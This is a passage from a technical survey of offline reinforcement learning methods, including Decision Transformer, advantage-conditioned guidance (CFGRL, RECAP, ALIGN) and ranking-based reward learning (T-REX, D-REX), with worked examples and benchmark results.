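| B | 0 | go to C |
| B | 1 | go to E |

The user at A wants a return of 1, but the pair (A, return 1) never occurs, so the formula divides zero by zero. The nearest return recorded at A is 0.6, and requesting it leads to F. A network that fitted a smooth trend at A would favour F even more strongly, because the higher of the two returns there went with F. To choose B, the network would have to generalise from D, where a return of 1 followed the road to B, and treat A as the same kind of junction. Both ways of generalising give the same training loss.

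More data might help. If drivers at B chose their exit regardless of where they came from, a quarter of the trips from A would eventually go through B to E, and the formula would pick B with certainty. But if drivers from A always continued to C, no amount of data would help.

The choice of outcome also matters. Suppose the label is the destination, and C and E are neighbours on the map. A request for E at A then resembles the request for C at A, for which the recorded trajectory went through B. At B, the data contains an exact record for E. The learner could therefore earn 1 by going from A through B to E, provided the user knows that E is the place worth reaching.

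### The case for dropping the optimality equation

The most practical argument for conditioning on the outcome is that training is stable. Every label comes from the log and stays fixed during training, whereas the targets in temporal-difference learning change whenever the network does. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds that the method needs no pessimism, because it never optimises a policy against learned values.

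The method also does not require Bellman completeness, since the network only has to represent the action probabilities in the formula above. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a finite-data bound in which an ordinary fitting error replaces the completeness error. However, the method needs other assumptions about randomness in the environment and how often the requested return occurs.

Proponents' most ambitious claim is that poor trajectories can help an outcome-conditioned learner produce good ones. Discarding poor trajectories also discards what they contain about balance, grasping or the layout of a maze. An outcome-conditioned learner keeps them as examples of low returns and uses one network for all requests, so what it learns from poor attempts can carry over to good ones. The same bound gives this claim some support, since low-return trajectories can inform predictions for high returns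 if the set of candidate policies is small and structured enough. But the bound cannot guarantee that the structure a network shares between requests is the right one, as the choice at A shows.

### Decision Transformer and RvS

Decision Transformer brought the approach to wide attention in 2021. It uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which takes the last several steps as a sequence of returns still to come, states and actions, and predicts the next action. Trained on 1% of an Atari-playing agent's recorded play, it was competitive with conservative Q-learning on three of four games and far behind on the fourth, Qbert. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets it averaged 75, against a published average of 64 for conservative Q-learning. But when Emmons and colleagues re-ran conservative Q-learning on updated versions of the datasets, it averaged 81.

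The advantage was clearer when rewards came late. In one task, the agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross a second, and reach a door in the third, where it gets the only reward. Trained on 10,000 random walks, Decision Transformer succeeded 95% of the time and conservative Q-learning 13%. A return label connects the first action directly with the final reward, whereas backups have to carry the information through every step between. But cloning only the successful walks also reached 95%, so this experiment is stronger evidence for judging whole trajectories by their results than for conditioning.

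A small experiment in the appendix bears more directly on generalisation. Chen and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 random walks on a 20-node graph, let it predict returns as well as actions, and biased those predictions towards short paths. The paths it generated were close to the shortest possible, and 15.8% were not part of any training walk. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding good segments already in the data.

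Emmons and colleagues then asked how much of this machinery was necessary. They used a plain network with two hidden layers and no memory of earlier steps. These are average scores, with conservative Q-learning's published figures for the mazes and the kitchen:

| Method | AntMaze | Kitchen robot | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 17 | 52 | 40 |
| Cloning the best trajectories | 41 | 37 | 56 |
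| Conservative Q-learning | 51 | 48 | 63 |
| Decision Transformer | 20 | – | 57 |
| Plain network, return as condition | 26 | 1 | 55 |
| Plain network, goal as condition | 54 | 54 | – |

The choice of condition mattered most. In the mazes and the kitchen, conditioning on a goal worked far better than conditioning on a return, and Emmons and colleagues suggest that the spatial information in a goal helps the network to generalise. The comparison with value-based methods slightly favours goal conditioning, because the user has to know what the reward is for, while value-based methods use only the rewards. Implicit Q-learning, which the comparison left out, had also scored higher on the medium and large mazes. In the kitchen, the goal-conditioned network barely beat plain behavioural cloning.

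Capacity also mattered, because one network has to represent good behaviour and all the worse kinds. Wider networks than usual did better on several tasks. Randomly switching off units during training (dropout), a standard guard against overfitting, helped with the small set of human kitchen demonstrations but hurt on one of the mazes and one of the hopper datasets. On the kitchen data, settings with almost the same error on held-out data differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4, so the supervised loss is a poor guide for choosing between them. These results weaken the argument for simplicity more than the argument for stability. When Emmons and colleagues re-ran conservative Q-learning with its public code, it scored only 11 in the mazes and 19 in the kitchen, which shows how fragile value-based training can be.

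On locomotion data from random policies, conservative Q-learning averaged 10 and the return-conditioned network 4. Both scores are poor, but they count against the claim that conditioning makes good use of bad data. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the claim more directly. They moved all the reward in the nine locomotion datasets to the last step of each trajectory, then trained Decision Transformer once on all the data and once on only the best tenth. It averaged 75 with the poor trajectories and 73 without them, a small difference given how much the runs varied. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, its success rate was 86% when trained on all the data and 91% when trained only on the successful attempts. A small plain network that cloned the best tenth scored 78 on the locomotion data. Conservative Q-learning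 scored 41, so return conditioning still had an advantage over that method when rewards came late.

### How the return enters the network

Work in 2026 has concentrated on a narrower question, how the network should receive the request. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that Decision Transformer's input is redundant. The request falls by exactly the reward received at each step, so the older requests in the sequence add only a list of past rewards. If the states and actions already contain everything relevant, that list is useless. Their version removes returns from the transformer's input and uses the latest one, $R$, to rescale the transformer's output $x$ just before the action prediction:

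$$x'=u(R)\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+v(R),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$, $u$ and $v$ are learned functions, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element.

The average over nine locomotion datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, though a single hopper dataset, which went from 68 to 99, supplied nearly half of the gain. Only blocking the older returns inside the original model gave an average of 75.3, so most of the gain seems to come from the rescaling rather than from removing redundancy. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* similarly reported in 2019 that multiplying the network's intermediate layers by a representation of the target worked much better than adding the target as one more input, because the network could no longer ignore it. The 2026 work leaves the training loss unchanged. If the older returns are redundant, both versions would therefore learn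 the same reweighted behaviour policy from unlimited data, and the gain must come from how the network fits and generalises from limited data.

A follow-up by the same group, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), repeats those locomotion scores and adds six datasets for a simulated robot hand. On those six, the approach averaged 53, compared with 32 for Decision Transformer, 20 for implicit Q-learning and 16 for conservative Q-learning. The 53 uses the best of several variants for each dataset, but the best single variant still averaged 48. Rescaling by the latest return worked poorly on these tasks, and the best variants used the whole sequence of returns. The group suggests that the hand's rewards jump abruptly and so reveal events that barely show in the state. If so, past rewards aren't redundant after all. On locomotion, the approach's 82.6 is about level with conservative Q-learning (2020)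 at 80.6 and implicit Q-learning (2021) at 77.0.

Users of these methods still have to choose a target. On one walking dataset that mixed mediocre and expert recordings, Emmons and colleagues found that a target of 100 produced about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. The policy could imitate either group but nothing in between. They tuned the target separately for each task. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the target adds considerably to the tuning when nobody knows the right value, and the 2026 follow-up still sets one by hand for each task.

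Some variants predict the target instead. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes Autotuned Decision Transformer, which uses values learned by implicit Q-learning, and Reinformer, which estimates the return with expectile regression. Both reintroduce a learned estimate of what is achievable, which the approach was meant to avoid. On the map, an upper expectile of the returns recorded from A can approach 0.6 but never exceed it, so this target sends the learner to F. A target of 1 would have to come from backups, and the network would still not have been trained on that target at A.

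## Conditioning on success or advantage: one step of improvement

An action's return label depends on everything that happened after it. On the map, the turn from A towards B got the label 0 because the driver then took the wrong road at B. A middle group of methods first estimates how good an action is on average if the demonstrators carry on as usual, and then clones with that estimate as the label.

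The estimate is the Q-value of the behaviour policy, $Q^\beta(s,a)$. Its average over the demonstrators' own choices is the value of the state, $V^\beta(s)$, and the difference between the two is the advantage:

$$A^\beta(s,a)=Q^\beta(s,a)-V^\beta(s).$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the demonstrators usually do in that state. The network learns to predict recorded actions, with an extra input indicating whether the advantage is positive. At test time, the user always sets this input to positive.

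Estimating $Q^\beta$ is easier than estimating the optimal Q-values, because the data come from the policy being evaluated. A network can fit the returns observed after each action, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate and avoids taking a maximum over actions, which would favour overestimated values. But each value is then the return expected if the demonstrators, with their usual mistakes, choose every later action.

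### The improved policy

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, gave the idea a general form, which they call CFGRL. Let $o$ be an event such as "the attempt succeeded" or "this action was better than usual", whose probability never falls as the advantage rises. The improved policy is

$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,p(o\mid s,a)^w,$$

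and they prove that its expected return is at least that of the behaviour policy for any power $w\ge 0$.

The proof starts with a single state $s$, where the new policy's average Q-value is $\mathbb{E}[Q^\beta p^w]/\mathbb{E}[p^w]$, with both averages taken over the demonstrators' choices. Since $Q^\beta$ and $p^w$ rise together, their covariance can't be negative, so this ratio is at least $V^\beta(s)$. Using the new policy for one step and then behaving like the demonstrators is therefore no worse than behaving like them throughout. If this holds in every state, then by the policy improvement theorem, using the new policy at every step is no worse either.

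Take a single decision with three actions, whose chances of success are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The demonstrators mostly choose the worst one:

| Power $w$ | Action 1 (0.2) | Action 2 (0.5) | Action 3 (0.9) | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (demonstrators) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

As the power grows, the policy approaches the best recorded action. As with return conditioning, an action that nobody took keeps probability 0.

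The formula seems to need a model of $p(o\mid s,a)$, but rearranging the Bayes' rule formula for return conditioning removes it:

$$\frac{p(o\mid s,a)}{p(o\mid s)}=\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s,o)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_w(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(a\mid s,o)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}\right)^{w}.$$

Ordinary cloning trains both policies on the right-hand side, one with the label and one without. A single network can represent both if the label is hidden in some training examples. Frans and colleagues hide it in 10% of them. At $w=1$ the formula reduces to the conditional policy, so cloning the successes is a special case, shown in the second row of the table.

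The ratio is particularly convenient for diffusion policies, which generate an action by following the gradient of its log-probability. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla_a\log\pi_w=\nabla_a\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)+w\,\big[\nabla_a\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s,o)-\nabla_a\log\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big].$$

This is classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making generated images follow their captions more closely. The bracketed term is the difference the label makes, and a weight $w$ above 1 amplifies it. The user can change $w$ at test time, whereas most methods need a new training run for each strength of optimisation.

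Guidance can improve even goal-conditioned cloning, which has no value function. The conditional policy is already proportional to $\pi_\beta$ times the chance of reaching the goal, so it corresponds to $w=1$. With $w$ fixed at 3, Frans and colleagues raised success from 4% to 30% for a simulated point in a giant maze, and from 13% to 37% on a block-moving task with camera images. For a simulated humanoid in a medium maze, with one policy choosing subgoals for another, success rose from 23% to 64%. Success fell on a few tasks and stayed near zero on some of the hardest.

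### The problem that success conditioning solves

Cloning the successes doesn't look like optimisation, since it involves no values and no maximum. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that it is the exact solution of an optimisation problem all the same:

$$\max_\pi\sum_s d_\beta(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\beta(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^+_\beta(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\le\sum_s d^+_\beta(s)\,I(s).$$

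Here $d_\beta(s)$ is how often the demonstrators visit state $s$, and $d^+_\beta(s)$ is the same count among successful trajectories only. The chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=\sum_a\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big)^2$$

measures how far the new policy moves from the old one. A little algebra shows that this is the same quantity that conservative Q-learning charges a policy for. The limit on the right is not a setting that anyone chooses. It comes from the data, through what Russo calls action-influence: $I(s)$ is the variance of the Q-values over the demonstrators' choices, divided by the square of their mean.

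He also proves that the relative gain from one improved choice, the size of the change in the policy, and the action-influence are equal in every state. In the three-action example, all three are 0.39, with the gain calculated as $(0.50-0.36)/0.36$.

The method therefore improves on the demonstrators only as much as their own choices affected the outcome. If they always do the same thing in a state, it cannot improve on them there. In Russo's example of a bad case, two options succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505, and the demonstrators choose each half the time. A policy cloned from the successes picks the better option 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

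This failure is mild because exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse, and we can detect the failure without new trials by comparing the new policy with the old one on recorded states. The chi-squared constraint also restricts how much the method can raise the probability of rare actions. If the demonstrators took an action with probability $\delta$, a fixed chi-squared limit lets the new policy take it with probability of order $\sqrt\delta$, compared with $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under the KL constraint of the previous methods. For an action taken once in ten thousand times, these probabilities are roughly 1% and 11%, up to constant factors.

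The result also covers returns. If they lie between 0 and 1, labelling each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return keeps the objective unchanged. But the theorem assumes exact conditioning, which a network trained on limited data only approximates. When actions have deterministic effects, Russo bounds the resulting change in success probability by $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the excess training loss, so better imitation of the successes leads to better performance.

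The first gradient step of training on successes points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step, the ordinary reinforcement learning update that changes the policy to raise its success rate directly. The two procedures coincide if the learner collects new attempts after every step, but if it keeps training on the old successes, it converges to the success-conditioned policy and stops there.

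### Advantage labels, weighting and filtering

Guidance can make up for some of this caution. In the two-option example, a power of 100 would raise the share of the better option from 50.5% to 88%, but a real diffusion policy is unlikely to work with a weight that large. Frans and colleagues used values up to 3 and found that performance sometimes declined beyond a certain point, probably because the policy moved too far from the data.

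Another remedy is to label actions by advantage instead of success. If the label marks actions with $A^\beta(s,a)\ge 0$, only the better of the two options gets it, and a policy conditioned on the label always takes that option. This requires Q-value estimates accurate enough to distinguish 0.505 from 0.495. Success conditioning doesn't require such estimates, which is partly why it is cautious.

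In the three-action example, the average success rate is 36%, so actions 2 and 3 get the positive label. The conditional policy chooses them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 and succeeds 60% of the time. With a higher threshold, only action 3 would get the label, and the policy would succeed 90% of the time. Raising the power has no effect here, because each action gets the positive label with probability 0 or 1, and both values stay the same when raised to a higher power.

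**Filtering** clones only the actions with positive advantage. With unlimited data, it gives the same policy as conditioning on the positive label, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The negative examples can therefore help a conditioned network only through generalisation, as is also true of poor trajectories in return conditioning. They are also used to train the unconditional policy that guidance needs.

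**Weighting** keeps all the data but makes good actions count for more. Advantage-weighted regression, which implicit Q-learning uses as its last step, maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and its ideal solution is $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ up to normalisation, the policy that the KL constraint also leads to. With $\alpha=0.25$ the example reaches 65%, about the same as guidance with a power of 2. But each record of action 3 then counts 16 times as much as a record of action 1, and the tenth of the data that contains action 3 supplies half of the total weight. The network in effect learns from fewer examples, and changing $\alpha$ means training again. Weighting remains in use for robot policies. *ALOE* (2026) caps the exponential weight so that no single example can dominate.

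Frans and colleagues compared guidance with weighting on 17 simulated tasks, using the same type of diffusion policy and the same value function for both. Guidance scored higher on 14 tasks and lower on 2. Each method had only four runs, the results varied widely between runs, and in one maze weighting scored 98% and guidance 75%. The results favour guidance overall, but the theory above does not fully explain them. The experiments used the hard label $A\ge 0$, for which the power $w$ should make no difference, but changing $w$ still improved performance.

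The extra gain has to come from the network, which doesn't represent the two policies exactly and extrapolates along the difference between them. One of their experiments also suggests this. A single network shared between the labels performed and extrapolated better than separate networks, which they attribute to shared representations. So even in a method with a proof of improvement, some of the improvement seems to come from generalisation.

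### Getting the network to use the label

A hard label throws away how much better one action is than another. Conditioning on the advantage itself would keep that information, but it creates a different problem, which Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, work out. Suppose the label $y$ is the advantage plus normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary guidance then samples from

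$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w\,(y-A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

up to normalisation. This favours actions whose advantage matches the request and penalises those that exceed it. In the example, the advantages are $-0.16$, $0.14$ and $0.54$, so a request for 0.14 with strong guidance selects action 2 and avoids action 3. A very high request avoids this mismatch but may lie outside anything the network saw in training.

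Their solution is to use two requests, a high one $y_+$ and a low one $y_-$, and to guide along the difference between the policies they produce. The squared terms in $A$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\,(y_+-y_-)}{\sigma^2}\,A(s,a)\Big).$$

This is the solution of the KL-constrained problem again, and it always prefers a higher advantage. Neither request needs to be extreme.

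The derivation assumes that the network responds to its label, but often it hardly does. On 20 simulated manipulation tasks, Zhou and Levine found that raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the actions less than half as much as changing the sampler's random seed. Replacing the true labels with random ones barely changed the direction of the training gradient. A larger transformer did not solve the problem.

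The reason is probably that the state already predicts most of the recorded action. Most states also have only one recorded action, so the data don't show how the action should change with the label. Zhou and Levine changed the training so that a separate network learns only the correction that the label makes to an unconditional policy. They also sampled several extra actions in each recorded state from the cloned policy and scored them with the value function, which gave the network examples of good and bad actions in the same state.

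Both changes made the policy more responsive and more successful. On 26 simulated tasks, the full method outperformed weighting, filtering, plain advantage conditioning and CFGRL, as well as methods that follow the value function more directly. Two-request guidance was clearly better than ordinary guidance with near-expert demonstrations, but the two were about equal with undirected play data, where most of the benefit came from training the network to respond. The extra actions bring back a risk that pure cloning avoids, because their labels depend on values that cannot be checked against the data, although a clone rarely proposes an action far from the data.

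### RECAP and learning from a robot's own attempts

The largest test of advantage conditioning so far comes from π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It describes RECAP, a method for improving a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

Each step has a reward of −1 and a failed attempt carries a large extra penalty, so the return is roughly minus the number of steps to success. A value network learns to predict the observed return from the images and the instruction. Its prediction is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of whatever mixture of people and earlier policies produced the data. The advantage of an action is the reward over the next few steps, plus the predicted value at the end of them, minus the predicted value at the start. If the advantage exceeds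 a threshold for the task, the action gets a positive label, which the policy receives as a short text input.

The policy trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the robot's own successes and failures, and corrections by people who take over when it goes wrong. Corrections always get a positive label. Amin and colleagues then sample with the positive label. They normally add no extra guidance, because they found that high guidance weights can push the robot into extreme, aggressive movements. They control the strength of optimisation through the threshold instead.

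They tested the model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, which take several minutes each. Compared with fine-tuning the same model on demonstrations alone, learning from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In a separate test with a strict criterion for how a shirt's collar should lie, two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, brought success to 97%.

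These gains came from both a new training method and new data, so we can't tell from them how much the label contributed. Amin and colleagues ran a better test on the simpler laundry task, where they used the same robot data to train advantage-weighted regression and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Both fell far short of RECAP's throughput. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. They argue that weighting works like a filter because it discards or gives almost no weight to a large part of the data. They didn't report results for cloning only the positively labelled actions, which would be the obvious further control.

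Other robotics groups have adopted similar methods. *DexPIE* (2026) uses the CFGRL policy for dexterous hands, and *Value as Memory* (2026) combines a binary advantage label with a guidance weight of 1 or more.

### ALIGN and two ways to lose the signal

In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) set up a controlled test of whether such labels help with imperfect demonstrations. One robot had to stack three bowls and another had to hang a key on a hook. For each task, the dataset combined 100 standard demonstrations with 100 that deliberately included failed attempts and recoveries.

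They argue that existing methods weaken the signal in two places. The first is in how they construct the label. These methods score two moments with a value network, subtract one score from the other and compare the result with a threshold, so small errors near the threshold flip the label. ALIGN instead trains a classifier to predict the label directly from a pair of images. The training pairs come from the standard demonstrations, and a pair counts as positive if the second image was taken more than 30 frames after the first. The label therefore measures progress through a normal attempt, which is only a proxy for advantage.

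The signal can also weaken on its way into the policy. Text in the instruction has to pass through the whole vision-language network before it reaches the part that generates movements. ALIGN feeds the label into every layer of that part, where it rescales the internal features. Wang and colleagues ran each policy 30 times per task:

| Training | How the label enters | Bowls | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
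| Cloning, standard data only | – | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Cloning, all data | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Thresholded value, as in RECAP | text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Thresholded stage progress | text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct classifier | text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct classifier (ALIGN) | every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the retry-heavy data made almost no difference to plain cloning, but the same data helped when it was labelled. On the bowls, the full method succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and the best earlier method in 17, a substantial gap even with so few trials. The evidence for the individual components is weaker. On the key task, the new classifier labelled held-out frames only slightly more accurately than the RECAP-style threshold (an F1 score of 89.9% against 88.5%), so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 8 successes to 12. Wang and colleagues say the results don't establish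 separate effects for the components. A finer, three-level label did no better on the bowls and clearly worse on the key task, where its success rate was 33%.

The weakness of text labels may also depend on the model. In a further experiment, a policy that was told which of three tasks to do only through a written instruction scored 0%, 27% and 0% on them. When it also received the task's identity at every layer, it scored 73%, 80% and 50%. If text influences a policy too little for it to follow instructions, a text label for advantage is unlikely to work either. The model behind RECAP saw advantage labels throughout its pretraining, so it may respond to them much better.

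### Where one step stops

On the route map, all of these methods have the same limit. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the one recorded trip from A through B, which ended at C, so the road to B is worth 0 and the road to F is worth 0.6. A bootstrapped evaluation of the behaviour policy does better because it also uses the trip from D. Half of the trips through B went on to E, so B is worth 0.5. Both estimates for B are below 0.6, so the positive label at A goes to F in both cases.

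The improved policy chooses E at B, but the estimate at A is still based on a driver who gets B wrong half the time. Evaluating the improved policy would raise the value of B to 1, and a second improvement step would then choose B at A. A single step corrects mistakes wherever they occur, but without accounting for the corrections it makes elsewhere.

Stronger guidance makes this worse. We treat the bootstrapped values as chances of success. With $w=1$, the policy at A still goes to B 45% of the time, but it now always continues from there to E, so its expected return from A is 0.78. With $w=4$, it goes to B only 33% of the time and earns 0.73. In the limit of very large $w$, it always drives to F and earns 0.6. All three returns exceed the clone's 0.55, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not cover whether stronger guidance does better than weaker guidance.

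*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving a policy once often worked better than repeatedly evaluating and improving it, which many researchers at the time saw as the obvious approach. All versions used the same code. On mediocre data for three simulated walking and running robots, one step averaged 75, several complete rounds of evaluation and improvement averaged 57, and continuous alternation between the two averaged 59. On data from random policies, the order reversed, with poor scores of 7, 11 and 10 respectively.

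They identify two reasons why repetition goes wrong. After the first step, the policy being evaluated is no longer the one that produced the data, so fewer records are relevant to it. Each round also selects for overestimates, and the next round builds on them. They recommend repetition when the dataset is large and covers many actions, and a single step when the demonstrators were fairly good but took a narrow range of actions. Their repeated versions lacked safeguards such as pessimism, so the experiment is weaker evidence against repetition that includes them.

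The labels and weights do not settle this question, because they can be computed from values from any source. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* points out that the one-step method and implicit Q-learning use the same weighted cloning but different values, and that implicit Q-learning's values reflect many steps of improvement. The experiments with CFGRL's advantage labels and Zhou and Levine's experiments also used values from implicit Q-learning. With those values, the positive label on the map can go to B.

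RECAP can instead get past the one-step limit by repeating the whole cycle with new data. Once the robot handles a later stage better, the earlier actions that lead to it have higher observed returns in the new data. For box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and doubled after the second.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, study a more limited kind of repetition, which repeats the search for a better policy without evaluating each new one. They train a chain of policies, keeping the first close to the data and each later one close to the one before it. If the values stay fixed and the constraint is an exact KL penalty, the chain gives the same result as a single larger step, because multiplying $\pi_\beta$ by $e^{h_1A}$ and then by $e^{h_2A}$ is the same as multiplying it by $e^{(h_1+h_2)A}$.

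With other constraints, the chain can reach new policies. Their example uses a squared-distance penalty and minimises $\tfrac12(x_1^2+2x_2^2)$ from the point $(1,1)$. Two steps of size 1 lead to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac19)$. A single step that reaches $\tfrac14$ in the first coordinate reaches $\tfrac17$ in the second, so no single step ends at the same point as the two steps.

They tested the chain on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, using Fujimoto and Gu's squared-distance method. With a tight constraint, one policy averaged 67 and a chain of four averaged 69. When they loosened the constraint to an intermediate range, the single policy fell to 42 and the chain reached 80. With a very loose constraint, the single policy scored 19 and the chain 41. The chain's main benefit was thus that it worked across a wider range of constraint strengths.

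It is less clear why longer chains help. In a control experiment, Choi and colleagues tied each later policy to the first one instead of to its predecessor, and the average score differed by less than a point. A longer chain also keeps its first policy, which supplies the targets for learning the values, closer to the data, so some of the gain may come from better-behaved value learning. When Choi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning's values, which don't depend on the policy, longer chains helped on some datasets and collapsed on some expert ones. With fixed values of 0.5 for B and 0.6 for F, a chain of any length would still end at F.

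## Doing better than demonstrators when no reward is recorded

Without their returns, the three trips on the route map are just A to B to C, D to B to E, and A to F. A learner has no reason to prefer E to C or F, so it has nothing to back up, request or label. To do better than its demonstrators, it must get a preference from somewhere else. It can infer a reward from a ranking of the trajectories and then optimise that reward, or it can imitate the demonstrators and rely on them choosing the right action more often than any single wrong one.

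### Inferring a reward from a ranking

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually one under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. A policy that maximises this reward therefore ends up about as good as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. T-REX needs only the states in each demonstration and a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best.

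A network $\hat r_\theta(s)$ assigns a reward to each state, and the predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$ of a trajectory is the sum over its states. Training minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\log\Big(1+e^{\hat J(\tau_i)-\hat J(\tau_j)}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. Each term is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability that $\tau_j$ is the better of the two. That probability is 0.5 when the predicted returns are equal and 0.88 when $\tau_j$ is ahead by 2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new policy on the learned reward by trial and error. T-REX thus needs no recorded reward, but it does need new interaction, which in the Atari experiments meant 50 million frames of play.

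For each of eight Atari games, the demonstrations were 12 full games played by partly trained programs and ranked by their true scores. The reward network could not see the score on the screen. The resulting policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, for example by 221 to 32 in Breakout. Cloning without access to the actions, which T-REX also lacks, scored below the average demonstration in every game. These scores are the best of three training runs, so they are somewhat higher than typical results. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games with less accurate rankings, which came from paid online workers who compared the videos and ordered between 63% and 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game.

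Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, then removed the need for a human ranking. Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrations and runs the clone at different noise levels, where the noise level $\epsilon$ is the probability of replacing each action with a random one. More noise generally means worse play, so D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories by noise level and gives them to T-REX. On seven Atari games and two simulated robots, D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, again using the best of three runs. To check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, they also trained control agents with a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better than this control in every game except Pong.

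The automatic ranking works only if the clone is clearly better than random behaviour. That isn't true on the route map, where the clone already takes each road half the time. Choosing among the recorded roads at random changes nothing, so there is no ranking to learn from. The method also doesn't protect against a demonstrator's bad habits. They fade as the noise increases, so they become a mark of good play in the ranking.

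### Why a reward fitted to poor trajectories can mislead

Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy $\hat\pi$ is certain to beat the demonstrations if

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap between the optimal policy and the average demonstration. On the right, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, which the bound multiplies by 200 when $\gamma=0.99$. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the features of the states $\hat\pi$ visits differ from those of the states the optimal policy visits. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they widen the gap on the left. But they also make the reward error harder to control, since a good policy visits states that poor demonstrations never reach, and the ranking gives little information about the reward there.

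Optimisation makes this worse because, like the maximum in offline Q-learning, it selects for overestimates. Trial and error can't correct them here because they are in the learned reward itself, so a learner that drives to an overrated stop receives the same inflated reward again.

A learned reward can also reproduce the ranking for the wrong reason. Suppose the ranking on the map is D–B–E, then A–F, then A–B–C. A reward of 1 for E and 0.5 for F fits this ranking and leads a learner at A through B to E. A reward of 1 for D and 0.5 for F predicts the same three returns, so it has the same training loss, but it sends the learner from A to F.

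Something similar happened in Pong, where even the best of T-REX's demonstrations lost by six points. The learned reward was higher for long games than for decisive ones, and the policy lost by only two points on average. D-REX's policy did worse, losing by almost ten points even though its demonstrations won by about four on average. In the game Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

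A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward was accurate. T-REX's reward for the game Q*bert was poor at predicting the true scores of better play, yet its policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy earned points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. D-REX's high score on the same game also came from a loophole.

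### Imitation at low temperature

A clone can beat its demonstrators without any reward if their mistakes differ enough. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model trained only to imitate earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts it imitates. As the first section explained, this required low-temperature sampling in their setting. A temperature $\tau$ changes the clone's probabilities to

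$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\propto\hat\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}.$$

Guidance also raises a quantity to a power, but that quantity measures how an action relates to a good outcome. Here it measures only how common the action is. The following table gives the chance that the clone chooses the right move, for three groups of demonstrators:

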